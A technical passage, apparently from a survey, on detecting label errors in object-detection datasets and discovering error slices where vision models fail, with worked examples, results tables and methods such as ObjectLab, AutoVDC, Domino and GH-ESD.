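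3. **The count matrix.** For each part, the program checks which classes reach their threshold. If several do, it picks the most probable. It then enters the part in a table that sets the given label against the likely true class. It leaves out parts that reach no threshold.
4. **The ranked list.** Parts whose likely class differs from their label are suspects. The program can sort them by the probability of the given label, lowest first, and a person works down the list.

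If the threshold is 0.80 for scratched and 0.90 for clean, the program flags a part labelled clean that scores 0.85 for scratched as probably scratched, but it does not flag a part labelled scratched that scores 0.85 for clean. A simpler rule that flags any part whose most probable class differs from its label would flag both. Separate thresholds correct for a model that is generally more confident about one class, as can happen when that class has far more examples.

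The count matrix for the plant might look like this:

| Given label | Probably clean | Probably scratched |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (900 parts) | 600 | 12 |
| Scratched (100 parts) | 3 | 60 |

The other 325 parts reach neither threshold. To estimate the total number of errors, the program scales each row up to the full number of parts with that label. It gets 900 × 12/612, or about 18 wrong "clean" labels, and 100 × 3/63, or about 5 wrong "scratched" ones. The plant can then see that its labellers miss scratches more often than they mark clean parts as scratched, and it can estimate roughly how long the review will take.

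Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds label errors exactly under certain assumptions. One is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the individual picture. In ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, this is plausible for a leopard, which people mistake for a jaguar far more often than for a bathtub. The method estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles carried the broader label "projectile". The assumption is weaker in inspection, because people overlook faint scratches more often than deep ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, the errors confident learning flagged did not match those people recognised.

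### Comparing a detector's boxes with the labels

Box labels can be wrong in four ways: a box may be missing, badly placed, assigned to the wrong class or drawn around nothing. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) explains that missing boxes are the hardest to find. A reviewer can find the other errors by checking the existing boxes, but has to search the whole image for a missing one. An automatic tool can find a missing box only if the detector draws a box around the unlabelled object.

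ObjectLab, a method from the company Cleanlab, ranks whole images. Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, calculate a score for three kinds of error, with low scores for suspicious boxes:

- For a badly placed box, the score is its similarity to the nearest overlapping prediction of the same class. Nine-tenths of this similarity is IoU. The rest depends on the distance between the edges, which separates cases where the IoU is zero.
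- For a wrong class, the program looks for a prediction of another class with a confidence above 0.95. A box labelled "bowl" that coincides with a confidently predicted cup scores close to 0.
- For a missing box, it looks for predictions with a confidence above 0.95 that are far from any labelled box of their class.

For each of the three kinds of error, ObjectLab combines the scores of an image's boxes into one score using softmin, a weighted average that gives low scores more weight. Three boxes with scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 have a plain average of 0.70 and a softmin of 0.50. The image's final score is the geometric mean of the three resulting scores. ObjectLab does not test for boxes drawn around nothing, because Tkachenko and colleagues did not come across any in the datasets they examined.

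In COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, 71 of the 100 worst-scoring training images had label errors. Of the 100 worst images ranked by mean average precision (mAP) instead, only 22 did. Among computer-generated street scenes with planted errors, 89 of the 100 worst-scoring images were mislabelled, compared with 49 of 100 in a set of 2,171 COCO photographs with known natural errors. Part of this gap arises because 22% of the street scenes contained errors and only 12% of the photographs did.

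*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) scores each box by its loss, the measure of disagreement between predictions and labels that training reduces. The method needs a two-stage detector, in which the first stage proposes regions that may contain an object and the second predicts the class and adjusts the box. Each box's score is the sum of the classification and position losses from both stages. If the first stage gives a 95% probability of an object where no label exists, its classification loss is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, compared with −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, if a label were there. A wrong class raises the second stage's classification loss, and a shifted box raises the position losses. The method also treats every labelled box as a proposal, so a label around empty background gets a score even if the detector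 predicted nothing there.

Schubert and colleagues reviewed 200 suspected label errors per dataset. Up to 71.5% were real errors on public datasets, and 97% were real on a company's private dataset of car parts. These figures measure precision, so they show that reviewers wasted little time, but not how many errors remained among the labels nobody reviewed.

A detector's own confidence is often too high, so *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) trains a second model that uses measurements about each predicted box to estimate the probability that the box is right. To find label errors, researchers collect the predictions that match no label at an IoU of 0.5 and sort them by this probability. The same imperfect labels determine which boxes count as right when the second model is trained, though cross-validation keeps it from memorising the labels under review.

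In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) train a segmentation model to find label errors instead of using hand-written scores. They create the training errors by deleting some labels, changing the class of others and adding false ones. The model learns to mark the altered places from the image, the altered labels and another model's predictions. The method works on outlines as well as boxes, so it could suit scratches. They also released 459 real label errors from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

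### A vision-language model as the judge

All these methods need a person to decide which suspects are real errors. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025), from Mercedes-Benz's research company in North America, tests whether a VLM can make that decision. The method first compares a detector's predictions with the labels. A label or prediction is a suspect if it has no match at an IoU of 0.65, or if the two match in location but differ in class. The VLM then receives a crop of the image with the box drawn on it and is asked whether the box contains the named object and fits it well enough.

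For the main test, the team altered about 30% of the labels in a test portion of KITTI, a public driving dataset. They measured success by F1, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if precision P and recall R are both high. With an untuned Llama, an open-weight VLM, the system's F1 was 0.60. The team then fine-tuned the model on labels with planted errors and a written reason for each answer, which raised precision to 0.94, recall to 0.92 and F1 to 0.93.

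The second test used nuImages, a larger driving dataset, and a detector trained on partly corrupted labels. The detector's proposals had a recall of 0.86 but a precision of only 0.19. For every 1,000 errors in the labels, it would propose about 4,500 suspected errors, of which 860 would be real. The tuned VLM would reduce these to about 990, of which 770 would be real, raising precision to 0.78. It could not recover the 140 errors that the detector never proposed.

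Without tuning, the VLMs were worst at recognising badly placed boxes. The table gives the share of each kind of planted KITTI error that a VLM recognised among the detector's proposals.

| Model | Badly placed | Wrong class | Missing label | Extra label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
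| Llama, untuned | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Llama, tuned with reasons | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A box shifted sideways by a third of its width still contains most of the car, so a model that only recognises what is in the box will accept it. To reject it, the model has to compare the edges of the box with those of the car. DeepSeek-VL2's results fit this explanation, since it accepted nearly every box around the right kind of object, whether or not the box fitted. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Vasa and colleagues expect VLMs to need less tuning as their spatial reasoning improves.

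They also ran the tuned system on the original KITTI labels, without planting any errors. It flagged 71 labels, of which 39 were previously unknown errors, mostly boxes around completely hidden objects. Its precision was therefore 55%, compared with 94% in the main test. Precision falls when there are fewer errors to find, because the number of false alarms stays about the same.

Automatic deletion is risky. In the main test, the system removed 696 of 758 planted errors but also 46 valid labels. Vasa and colleagues note that the valid labels it removes often belong to rare or difficult objects, whose loss harms a dataset most. They recommend that people check what the VLM flags.

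Every method that compares labels with a model trained on them also misses mistakes that labellers make every time, because the model learns the mistakes and its predictions match the wrong labels. At the steel plant that Andrew Ng described, two people drew boxes differently. These methods can detect that inconsistency, but they would probably have found nothing if both people had followed the same wrong rule.

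### What tests on real errors found

Researchers can easily count the planted errors a tool missed because they know where they put them, but to count missed natural errors, somebody first has to relabel the images more thoroughly. Penquitt and colleagues did this for pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images as part of REC✓D (pronounced "rechecked"), a procedure that combines automatic proposals with review by many people. Among pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall whom reviewers clearly recognised, they found 330 with a missing or badly placed label.

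They then counted how many of these errors the automatic methods could find. Of the 330 pedestrians, the detector YOLOX detected 186 and Cascade R-CNN detected 260. Even a person who checked all of YOLOX's boxes would miss 44% of the errors. Without the minimum height, the methods missed up to 66%. Scoring methods such as ObjectLab cannot find the missed errors, because they only rank the boxes that a detector proposes.

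*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, September 2026) extended this work to four public datasets. Workers put a point on every object they could see and drew a box around each point. At least 11 people then chose a class for each box. The table compares the old labels with the new ones. "Large and clear" objects are at least 40 pixels tall and received at least 80% of the votes for one class.

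| Dataset | Objects, old labels | Objects, new labels | Missing boxes | Badly placed boxes | Missing, large and clear | Badly placed, large and clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 22,710 | 7,167 | 961 | 2,174 |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 16,219 | 7,736 | 2,685 | 3,497 |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 3,654 | 2,210 | 761 | 1,290 |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5,249 | 2,385 | 2,229 | 1,318 |

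The number of objects rose by 60% on KITTI and 40% on COCO, but by less than 10% on the other two datasets. Missing boxes were the most common error on all four, and wrong classes affected at most 2.6% of labels. But for large and clear objects, badly placed boxes outnumbered missing ones on every dataset except Cityscapes. The distinction between missing and badly placed boxes is somewhat arbitrary. The team counted a box as missing only if its IoU with every old box was at most 0.1, so an unlabelled person partly behind a labelled one can count as badly placed.

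Much of the increase on KITTI comes from a difference in labelling rules. The original labellers marked some regions as "don't care" and did not label the objects inside them, such as a distant row of parked cars, but the new labels include these objects. The team counted 17,371 missing boxes in the KITTI training portion. Of these, 4,933 were outside the "don't care" regions, and only 425 of those were at least 40 pixels tall. The count of 425 is the best guide to how often the original labellers overlooked something they should have seen.

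COCO has a similar complication, because its labellers could draw one box around a whole crowd or a pile of fruit. The new labels give each object its own box, so the number of labelled carrots rose by 450% and the number of labelled books by 177%. In a separate check of 600 COCO images, experts estimated that the old labels missed 13% of visible objects, which is hard to reconcile with a 40% rise in labelled objects. The experts counted about 8 objects per image, while the new labels have about 10, so the experts were probably less strict about what counts as a separate object.

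Before a plant counts its label errors, it has to decide whether very small marks need labels. Under Bosch's rule that marks of up to 8 by 8 pixels are acceptable, an unlabeled scratch within that limit is not an error. If the plant wants the model to find such marks anyway, thousands of labels may be missing.

### How the detection methods scored

Penquitt and colleagues used the new labels as a reference to test the detection methods on tens of thousands of natural errors. They also tested a much simpler method, which takes all predictions that match no label and sorts them by the detector's confidence. The table shows each method's best F1 for all errors and for large, clear ones.

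| Method | KITTI | COCO | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.44 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.29 |
| MetaDetect | 0.24 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.26 |
| ObjectLab | 0.37 / 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.24 |
| Instance-wise loss | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.16 |

Plain confidence had the highest F1 on all four datasets when all errors were counted. For large and clear errors, MetaDetect led on three datasets, but by a wide margin only on KITTI. All of these scores are far below the 0.93 that AutoVDC reached on planted errors. The test did not include AutoVDC, so its F1 on these natural errors is unknown.

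The comparison is not entirely fair to two of the methods. ObjectLab scores whole images, so the team had to adapt it to score individual boxes. The loss method only works with a two-stage detector, so it used Cascade R-CNN while the others used Grounding DINO, a detector that can find objects from a text description. When every method used Cascade R-CNN, confidence fell from 0.44 to 0.10 on Pascal VOC and all four methods scored about the same. This suggests that a plant will gain more from a better detector than from a more elaborate score.

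Natural errors are probably harder to find than planted ones because human labellers mostly overlook small or half-hidden objects, which detectors also tend to miss. Researchers usually plant errors at random, so many fall on large, plainly visible objects that any detector finds.

### The effect on measured scores

Missing labels distort precision and recall in opposite directions. Suppose an image shows ten helmets, the labels include only eight, and a detector finds those eight and one of the unlabelled ones. Its true precision is 100% and its true recall is 90%. Measured against the labels, its precision is 8 out of 9, or 89%, because the evaluation program counts the unlabelled helmet as a false alarm. Its measured recall is 100% because it found all eight labelled helmets.

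When Vasa and colleagues evaluated their detector on the KITTI labels with planted errors, its measured average precision fell from 0.38 to 0.22, although the detector had not changed. Average precision recovered to 0.33 after the tuned system removed the labels it judged wrong.

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on the old and new labels of each dataset and concluded that the scores changed but the rankings stayed largely stable. On COCO, Grounding DINO's mAP50-95 fell from 56.9% to 52.1%, but it still ranked first, and only detectors with similar scores changed places.

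KITTI is an exception. Under the new labels, RT-DETR, which the team had trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5% to 27.3% because it had learned to ignore many of the objects that the new labels include. Grounding DINO, which had no such training, rose from 29.2% to 39.4% and moved from fourth place to first. The two detectors rank in opposite order under the old and new labels, so it matters whether a test set's labelling rules match the intended use.

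### Soft labels for ambiguous objects

Some objects have no single correct label, even for careful annotators. In KITTI, for example, a vehicle may look like both a car and a van. A soft label records this ambiguity by storing each class's share of the votes. If 8 of 11 people choose "van" and 3 choose "car", the soft label is 0.73 van and 0.27 car, while an ordinary label would keep only "van". With soft labels, a plant can exclude doubtful cases when it counts label errors, as Penquitt and colleagues did with their 80% limit.

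In REC✓D, the reviewers answered two easier questions instead of one difficult one, first whether the object was a real human and then what the person was doing, since KITTI has separate classes for pedestrians, cyclists and seated people. The program multiplied the two results, so if 90% recognised a human and 80% saw someone standing or walking, the probability of a pedestrian was 0.72. Three experts rated a sample of the boxes, and those they marked "maybe" had an average probability of 0.48, close to the expected 0.5.

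Suggesting an answer on the screen can bias the votes. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class received 90% of the votes on average, compared with 73% when people saw no suggestion. There was no such effect on KITTI. A statistical correction removed more than half of the bias for kitchen objects. Asking without a suggestion avoids the bias but took about twice as long. The same bias may affect an inspector who reviews parts marked "probably scratched".

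### The cost of review and the risk of careless correction

The four-dataset project used 5,000 hours of work from a provider in India, which cost €4.50 an hour, or €22,500 in total. Drawing or checking a box took 6 to 12 seconds on average and a single vote about 2 seconds, so 11 votes on an object took 17 to 21 seconds. Ambiguous objects that needed 44 votes took over 100 seconds. A plant would pay far more per hour if its own inspectors had to judge the images.

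A good ranking reduces review time. On COCO, only 2.1% of all predictions without a matching label pointed to real errors, so a team that reviewed them all with 11 votes each would spend about 17 minutes of working time per error. At the best setting of the confidence ranking, 38% pointed to real errors, which cuts the time to just under a minute per error. However, this setting finds only half of the errors.

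Spending less on the review can make the labels worse. In REC✓D's cheapest method, 11 people answered a single question, whether the object was a pedestrian, and this introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues found that such low-cost methods added more errors than they removed. Chance accounts for part of this. Suppose 90% of people would recognise a particular pedestrian, and a label is kept only if more than 80% of the votes agree. With 11 votes, the pedestrian needs at least 9 and falls short about 9% of the time. With 33 votes, this happens about 4% of the time.

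New labels should not simply replace old ones either, because that would delete correct boxes. On COCO, 3,057 of the original boxes had no counterpart in the new labels. The team reviewed them manually and accepted 2,037 as valid. On Pascal VOC, it accepted about 95% of such boxes.

If engineers correct only the test labels that differ from their own model's predictions, the model's measured accuracy rises by more than it should, because they remove errors that count against the model but leave those where the label and the prediction are wrong in the same way. To avoid this, they can choose labels for review without using the model under test, and have people search a random sample of images in full. They can also use this sample to estimate, with a Wilson interval, how many errors the automatic search missed.

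## Finding the kinds of image on which a model fails

Once a team has corrected the worst label errors, most of the remaining disagreements between labels and predictions are the model's mistakes. Suppose a detector misses 600 of 10,000 pedestrians. To predict which pedestrians it will miss in new images, engineers need a description of the kind it misses, such as "people in dark clothes who are partly hidden by a parked car", and not just a list of the 600. Methods that search for error slices try to derive such descriptions from the list.

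An error slice must have a high error rate, and its members must share a property that a person can name. As Gannamaneni and colleagues point out, a group made up of all the failures has an error rate of 100% but adds nothing to what the engineers already knew. Looking only at the failures can also mislead, because a property that is common among them may be just as common among the pedestrians that the detector found. For example, if 300 of the 600 missed pedestrians wore dark clothes, and so did 5,000 of all 10,000 pedestrians, the detector missed 6% of those in dark clothes and 6% of the others, so clothing made no difference.

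Researchers choose how much worse than average a slice must be. Gannamaneni and colleagues mostly require 1.5 times the average error rate, which is 9% if the average is 6%. Chen and colleagues require an average score at least 0.2 below the overall score, which means an error rate of at least 26% for a classifier that averages 6%.

The kinds of image on which a model fails are hard to find because images rarely come with descriptions. Some methods group similar images and then describe the groups. Others describe every image and then search the descriptions.

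### Clustering first and describing later

Spotlight, an early clustering method, searches the model's own embeddings for regions where errors are frequent. It returns groups of pictures without descriptions, so a person has to work out what each group has in common. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced, automates this last step as well:

1. **Embed.** CLIP, or a similar model for medical data, turns each picture into an embedding that a program can compare directly with text.
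2. **Slice.** The program assumes that every picture belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The program adjusts the groups until they fit the data as well as possible.
3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then picks the closest match from thousands of phrases. For a slice of vintage cars, the subtraction removes most of what says "car" and leaves what says "vintage".

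In the second step, the fit of a picture to a group is

P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ

where γ sets the balance between appearance and error. With γ at 0, the program groups pictures only by how they look. With a high γ, it separates night pictures with missed pedestrians from night pictures with detected ones, even if they look alike.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases with a known weakness, using photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. In each case they made a subclass rare, tied the correct answer to a misleading cue or corrupted the labels of one subclass. They used both trained models and simulated predictions. Domino found the weakness in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the first phrase Domino produced named the slice or gave a synonym for 35% of rare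 subclasses, 41% of misleading cues and 39% of subclasses with bad labels. When the weakness came from a misleading cue, a much simpler method, which sorts pictures by their combination of true and predicted class, found photographs from the slice more accurately than Domino. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give engineers a false sense of security.

Later methods form the clusters differently. FACTS first trains the model to rely more on misleading cues, which makes the resulting errors easier to separate, and then clusters in CLIP's embedding space. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) favours tight clusters, and its case studies show coherent groups of faces, chest X-rays and pedestrians. Spotlight also produced coherent groups on the X-rays. VISLIX adds a screen where experts can explore the clusters.

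The usual score for such methods is Precision@10. A method ranks the pictures in a slice by how well they fit it, and the score is the share of the top ten that belong to the known weakness. *GH-ESD* reports that Domino and FACTS both scored a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with swapped backgrounds. On NICO++, which combines six kinds of object with six contexts, FACTS scored 0.56 to 0.62 and Domino 0.24 to 0.27. A perfect score on a dataset with one obvious misleading cue is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will do on harder data.

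### What people concluded from the clusters

A cluster is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a model to recognise objects in COCO photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each examined 12 slices. Some slices came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students saw 20 pictures per slice, with the errors marked, and described the kind of picture on which they thought the model did badly.

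Johnson and colleagues then looked for new pictures that matched the description in each of the 180 hypotheses, and found enough to check 136 of them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. The share of correct hypotheses was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

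Even with Domino, about one hypothesis in four was wrong, and a company that acted on a wrong one would have collected the wrong pictures. The true share may be slightly higher, because the researchers used CLIP to find the matching pictures and Domino also uses CLIP to build its slices. But the students had no special knowledge of the subject, and an inspector who looks at castings every day might do better.

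Hypotheses based on slices that looked convincing were no more reliable than others. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched a student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods select the failures within a group and leave out the successes. Suppose a dataset has 200 pictures of broccoli on pizza and the model misses the broccoli in 30 of them, which is no worse than usual. A slice of 20 of these misses would look coherent but suggest a weakness that doesn't exist.

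The students also disagreed with each other. Three students described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices and all different for 30%. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let people check a hypothesis immediately, including against images that contradict it. A team can do this without special software by searching its data for all images that fit the description, including those the model got right, and measuring the model's error rate on them.

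### Tagging first and searching later

If every picture already has tags, those tags describe each slice, and the program only has to count how often the model fails for each tag and combination of tags. For a detector, the labelled boxes provide some of the tags, namely an object's size, its shape and how crowded its surroundings are. HiBug2 uses a version of GPT to produce the rest.

Chen and colleagues ask for attributes of the main object, the background and the whole picture, such as its sharpness. To find attributes specific to the dataset, they show GPT pairs of pictures and ask how the two differ. They also look for attributes that make the task difficult by asking, for example, what might hide an object or blur the boundary between two classes. They fix a list of tags for each attribute before tagging the whole dataset, because an earlier version without such a list mixed up meanings.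 For example, its tags for "wheel" sometimes described shape and sometimes colour.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten attributes with four tags each give 40 slices with one tag, 720 with two, 7,680 with three and 53,760 with four. HiBug2 reduces the work as follows:

1. **Level-by-level growth.** The program counts all slices with one tag, then those with two, then those with three. It looks for the pictures of a larger combination only among those of a smaller one, so it doesn't have to go through the whole dataset each time.
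2. **Pruning.** It drops every slice with fewer than 10 pictures and does not extend it. This is safe because an added tag can only keep the number of pictures the same or reduce it. If only six pictures show a cyclist at night, no more than six can show a cyclist at night in rain.
3. **Joining.** It builds new candidates only from surviving slices that differ in one tag. "Night, rain" and "night, cyclist" become "night, rain, cyclist".
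4. **Removal of uninformative tags.** After counting, it removes slices on which the model does better than on the slice they came from. If the error rate is 40% at night and 35% for red cars at night, the colour red does not help to explain the failures.

The program cannot prune by error rate in the same way, because adding a tag can raise or lower the error rate. A model with an average error rate on night pictures may still fail badly on pictures of wet nights. Steps 1 to 3 do not depend on the model, so a team can run them once per dataset and repeat only the last step for each new model.

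The search was about 510 times faster than checking every combination of four attributes against every picture, and about 115 times faster for combinations of three. Much of this speedup comes from level-by-level growth alone. Pruning and joining made the search 7 times faster for four attributes and 12 times faster for three.

The number of error slices returned matters more to an engineer than speed. On cars and pedestrians in KITTI, HiBug2 returned 4,808 error slices for the detector YOLOv8 and 2,014 for CO-DINO, the detector with the fewest. No team can investigate thousands of slices one by one, and many of them overlap. Across four detectors, the worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average, compared with 31% for three image classifiers. Chen and colleagues infer that detectors mostly fail where the task is hard, whereas the classifiers' failures depend more on the distribution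 of the data.

### Correcting for unreliable tags

Programs sometimes tag images wrongly, and the mistakes usually make a weak slice look better than it is. Suppose a program tags some pedestrians as wearing dark clothes, and the detector misses 20% of the tagged pedestrians and 5% of the untagged ones. A check by hand shows that 70% of the tagged pedestrians wear dark clothes and 95% of the untagged ones do not. The 20% miss rate is therefore an average over a group that includes 30% who do not wear dark clothes.

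Let x be the detector's true miss rate for pedestrians in dark clothes and y its rate for all others. The two observed rates are mixtures of x and y:

0.70x + 0.30y = 0.20

0.05x + 0.95y = 0.05

The solution is x = 0.27 and y = 0.04, so the detector misses about 27% of pedestrians in dark clothes, not 20%. Gannamaneni and colleagues use the general form of this correction. If a is the share of tagged objects that have the property, b the share of untagged objects that lack it, and e₁ and e₀ the observed error rates of the two groups, then

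x = (b·e₁ − (1 − a)·e₀) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.19 − 0.015) / 0.65, or 0.27. The correction divides the observed difference between the groups by a + b − 1, which here raises it from 15 to 23 percentage points.

If a + b is close to 1, the formula breaks down. This happens, for example, when 30% of tagged and 30% of untagged pedestrians wear dark clothes, so the tag doesn't help identify who wears them. The program then discards the slice as invalid. Even when a + b is well above 1, the result depends on how precisely the team knows a and b. Gannamaneni and colleagues check 60 objects for each tag value. If 42 of the 60 tags are right, a is estimated at 70%, but the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 80%, and the corrected miss rate can lie between 24% and 32%.

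The correction also assumes independence, meaning that the detector misses pedestrians in dark clothes equally often whether or not the program tagged them correctly. Blur, distance and poor light can break this assumption because they cause errors in both the tagging program and the detector. Suppose the program tagged a tenth of all pedestrians, and the detector misses dark-clothed pedestrians without a tag 30 percentage points more often than those with one. The true miss rate is then about 39%, above the corrected 27%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that independence does not always hold, but they leave out the extra terms that would account for this because estimating them takes too much manual work.

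They tested the correction on CelebA, a set of 202,599 portraits whose human-made labels provide a reference. The model had to recognise that each picture shows a person, and it failed on about 6%, often when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the error rate based on automatic tags was 38%, the corrected rate 61% and the true rate 69%. For people in hats without a beard, the correction raised the rate too far, from 33% to 69%, when the true rate was 51%. The ranking of slices was more accurate than the individual rates. The seven worst slices after correction included the six that were truly worst.

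On the same portraits, the worst slice from Domino contained 64% of the pictures on which the model failed. It shared few pictures with any of the five truly worst slices, which suggests that Domino had mostly collected failures of many kinds. Spotlight's worst slice had an error rate of 92%, but the researchers could not tell from the pictures what defined it. Unlike a search through fixed tags, however, both methods can find weaknesses outside a predefined list of properties.

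Gannamaneni and colleagues then examined pedestrians in street and railway scenes, leaving out those too small to tag. One of the five worst slices for a detector on BDD100K, a driving dataset, contained 14% of the pedestrians and had a corrected miss rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. For a railway model, the main weakness concerned age. That result is less certain because only 42% of the people tagged as young were young, while 97% of the adult tags were correct. At those rates, the formula multiplies any observed difference, and any error in it, by about 2.6.

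### Testing written hypotheses

Separate tags cannot describe some weaknesses. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" omit that a person is in front of the bicycle, and no ordinary tag describes a dumpster that looks like a truck. *GH-ESD*, a method from Apple first titled SliceLens, describes weaknesses in whole sentences instead.

A language model first writes hypotheses about where the vision model might fail. It draws some from general knowledge of the task, such as "bicycle at night", and derives others from descriptions of sample images. A VLM then examines one object at a time, with its position marked, and answers whether the hypothesis applies. Instead of using the answer itself, the program compares the raw values z that the VLM assigns to "yes" and "no":

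score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the VLM favours "yes". For example, if "yes" has a value of 2 and "no" a value of 0, the score is 0.88.

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more frequent as the score rises. The program keeps objects with a score above 0.5, sorts them and moves a window along the list. In each window it fits a straight line to the errors. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, which means that the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for every 0.1 of score. In one example, the test rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and left "cars occluded severely by trees" undecided because there were too few of them.

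The steepest of many slopes may be due to chance, especially since a window may contain as few as five objects. The Apple team therefore also tried a rank correlation, which measures whether errors and scores rise together, and required it to be statistically significant. This gave an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope, and the results remained stable after a correction for multiple tests.

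To compare methods, the team built a benchmark from about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. They collected the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, and three experienced researchers defined 42 hypotheses that explain them, 21 for each task. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the hypotheses. On the detection half, the scores were:

| Measure | FACTS | HiBug | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
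|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@5 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Precision@10 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Precision@20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

FACTS works on whole images, so an image had to count as wrong if any box in it was wrong. This penalises FACTS, because one missed bicycle makes a street scene count as wrong even if twenty cars in it were detected correctly. HiBug2 is a fairer comparison. With the same language model as GH-ESD, its Precision@5 rose to 0.77, almost level with GH-ESD, but its Precision@10 stayed at 0.63. On the segmentation half, GH-ESD scored 0.81, with no competing method for comparison. It failed completely on one slice, surfboards on land.

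The benchmark is easier than real work in one respect, because the team replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the defined slices. This removed scattered errors that would have made the search harder. Most of the success came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses based on that knowledge alone scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those derived from the images alone and 0.73 for both together. A plant with an unusual product may gain less from this approach, because a language model probably knows less about the plant's own castings than about common objects such as bicycles.

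The VLM, a small open-weight model that runs on the user's own hardware, took 10 seconds per 1,000 images on one data-centre graphics processor. GPT-4o took five minutes and was only slightly more accurate.

### Explanations from the model's own concepts

CLIP and VLMs describe images using their own features, which may not be the ones that led the tested model to its mistake. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's size or beak shape, and then derives the class from these predictions alone. Any wrong answer must therefore come from wrong concept predictions or from the way the model combines them.

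The method selects the concepts that most affect the final answer on misclassified pictures. It then groups these pictures by the values the model predicted for those concepts. To explain a group, the method changes one concept at a time and measures how much this alters a picture's probability of belonging to the group. The concepts with the largest effect become the explanation.

In one group, the model mistook land birds for water birds. CB-SLICE traced these failures to the concept "medium size", which the model had wrongly predicted. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds. Water in the background does not seem to be the cause, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In other groups, which an engineer would treat differently, the model predicted every important concept correctly but still gave the wrong class, usually because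 that combination of concepts was rare in training.

Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets with known weaknesses. The table gives Precision@10 on models that learned concepts and classes together.

| Dataset | Spotlight | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
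| MNIST-Sum (sums of two digits) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Domino's score on Waterbirds is 0.62 here, but *GH-ESD* lists it as 1.00. The tests used different models, and Konforti and colleagues sampled new validation images that kept the misleading link between bird and background. Such choices affect a method's score so much that scores from different papers are not comparable.

CB-SLICE needs a specially trained model and labels for the concepts, including 112 concepts for the birds' bodies. It suits a company willing to build such a model, but it cannot explain an ordinary detector already in use. It groups only misclassified pictures, so the team must also measure the error rate on all pictures with the same combination of concepts before calling the group an error slice.

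### False discoveries among thousands of slices

A search through many slices will find some that look weak by chance. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the arithmetic for independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, with 20 tests and more than 99% with 100.

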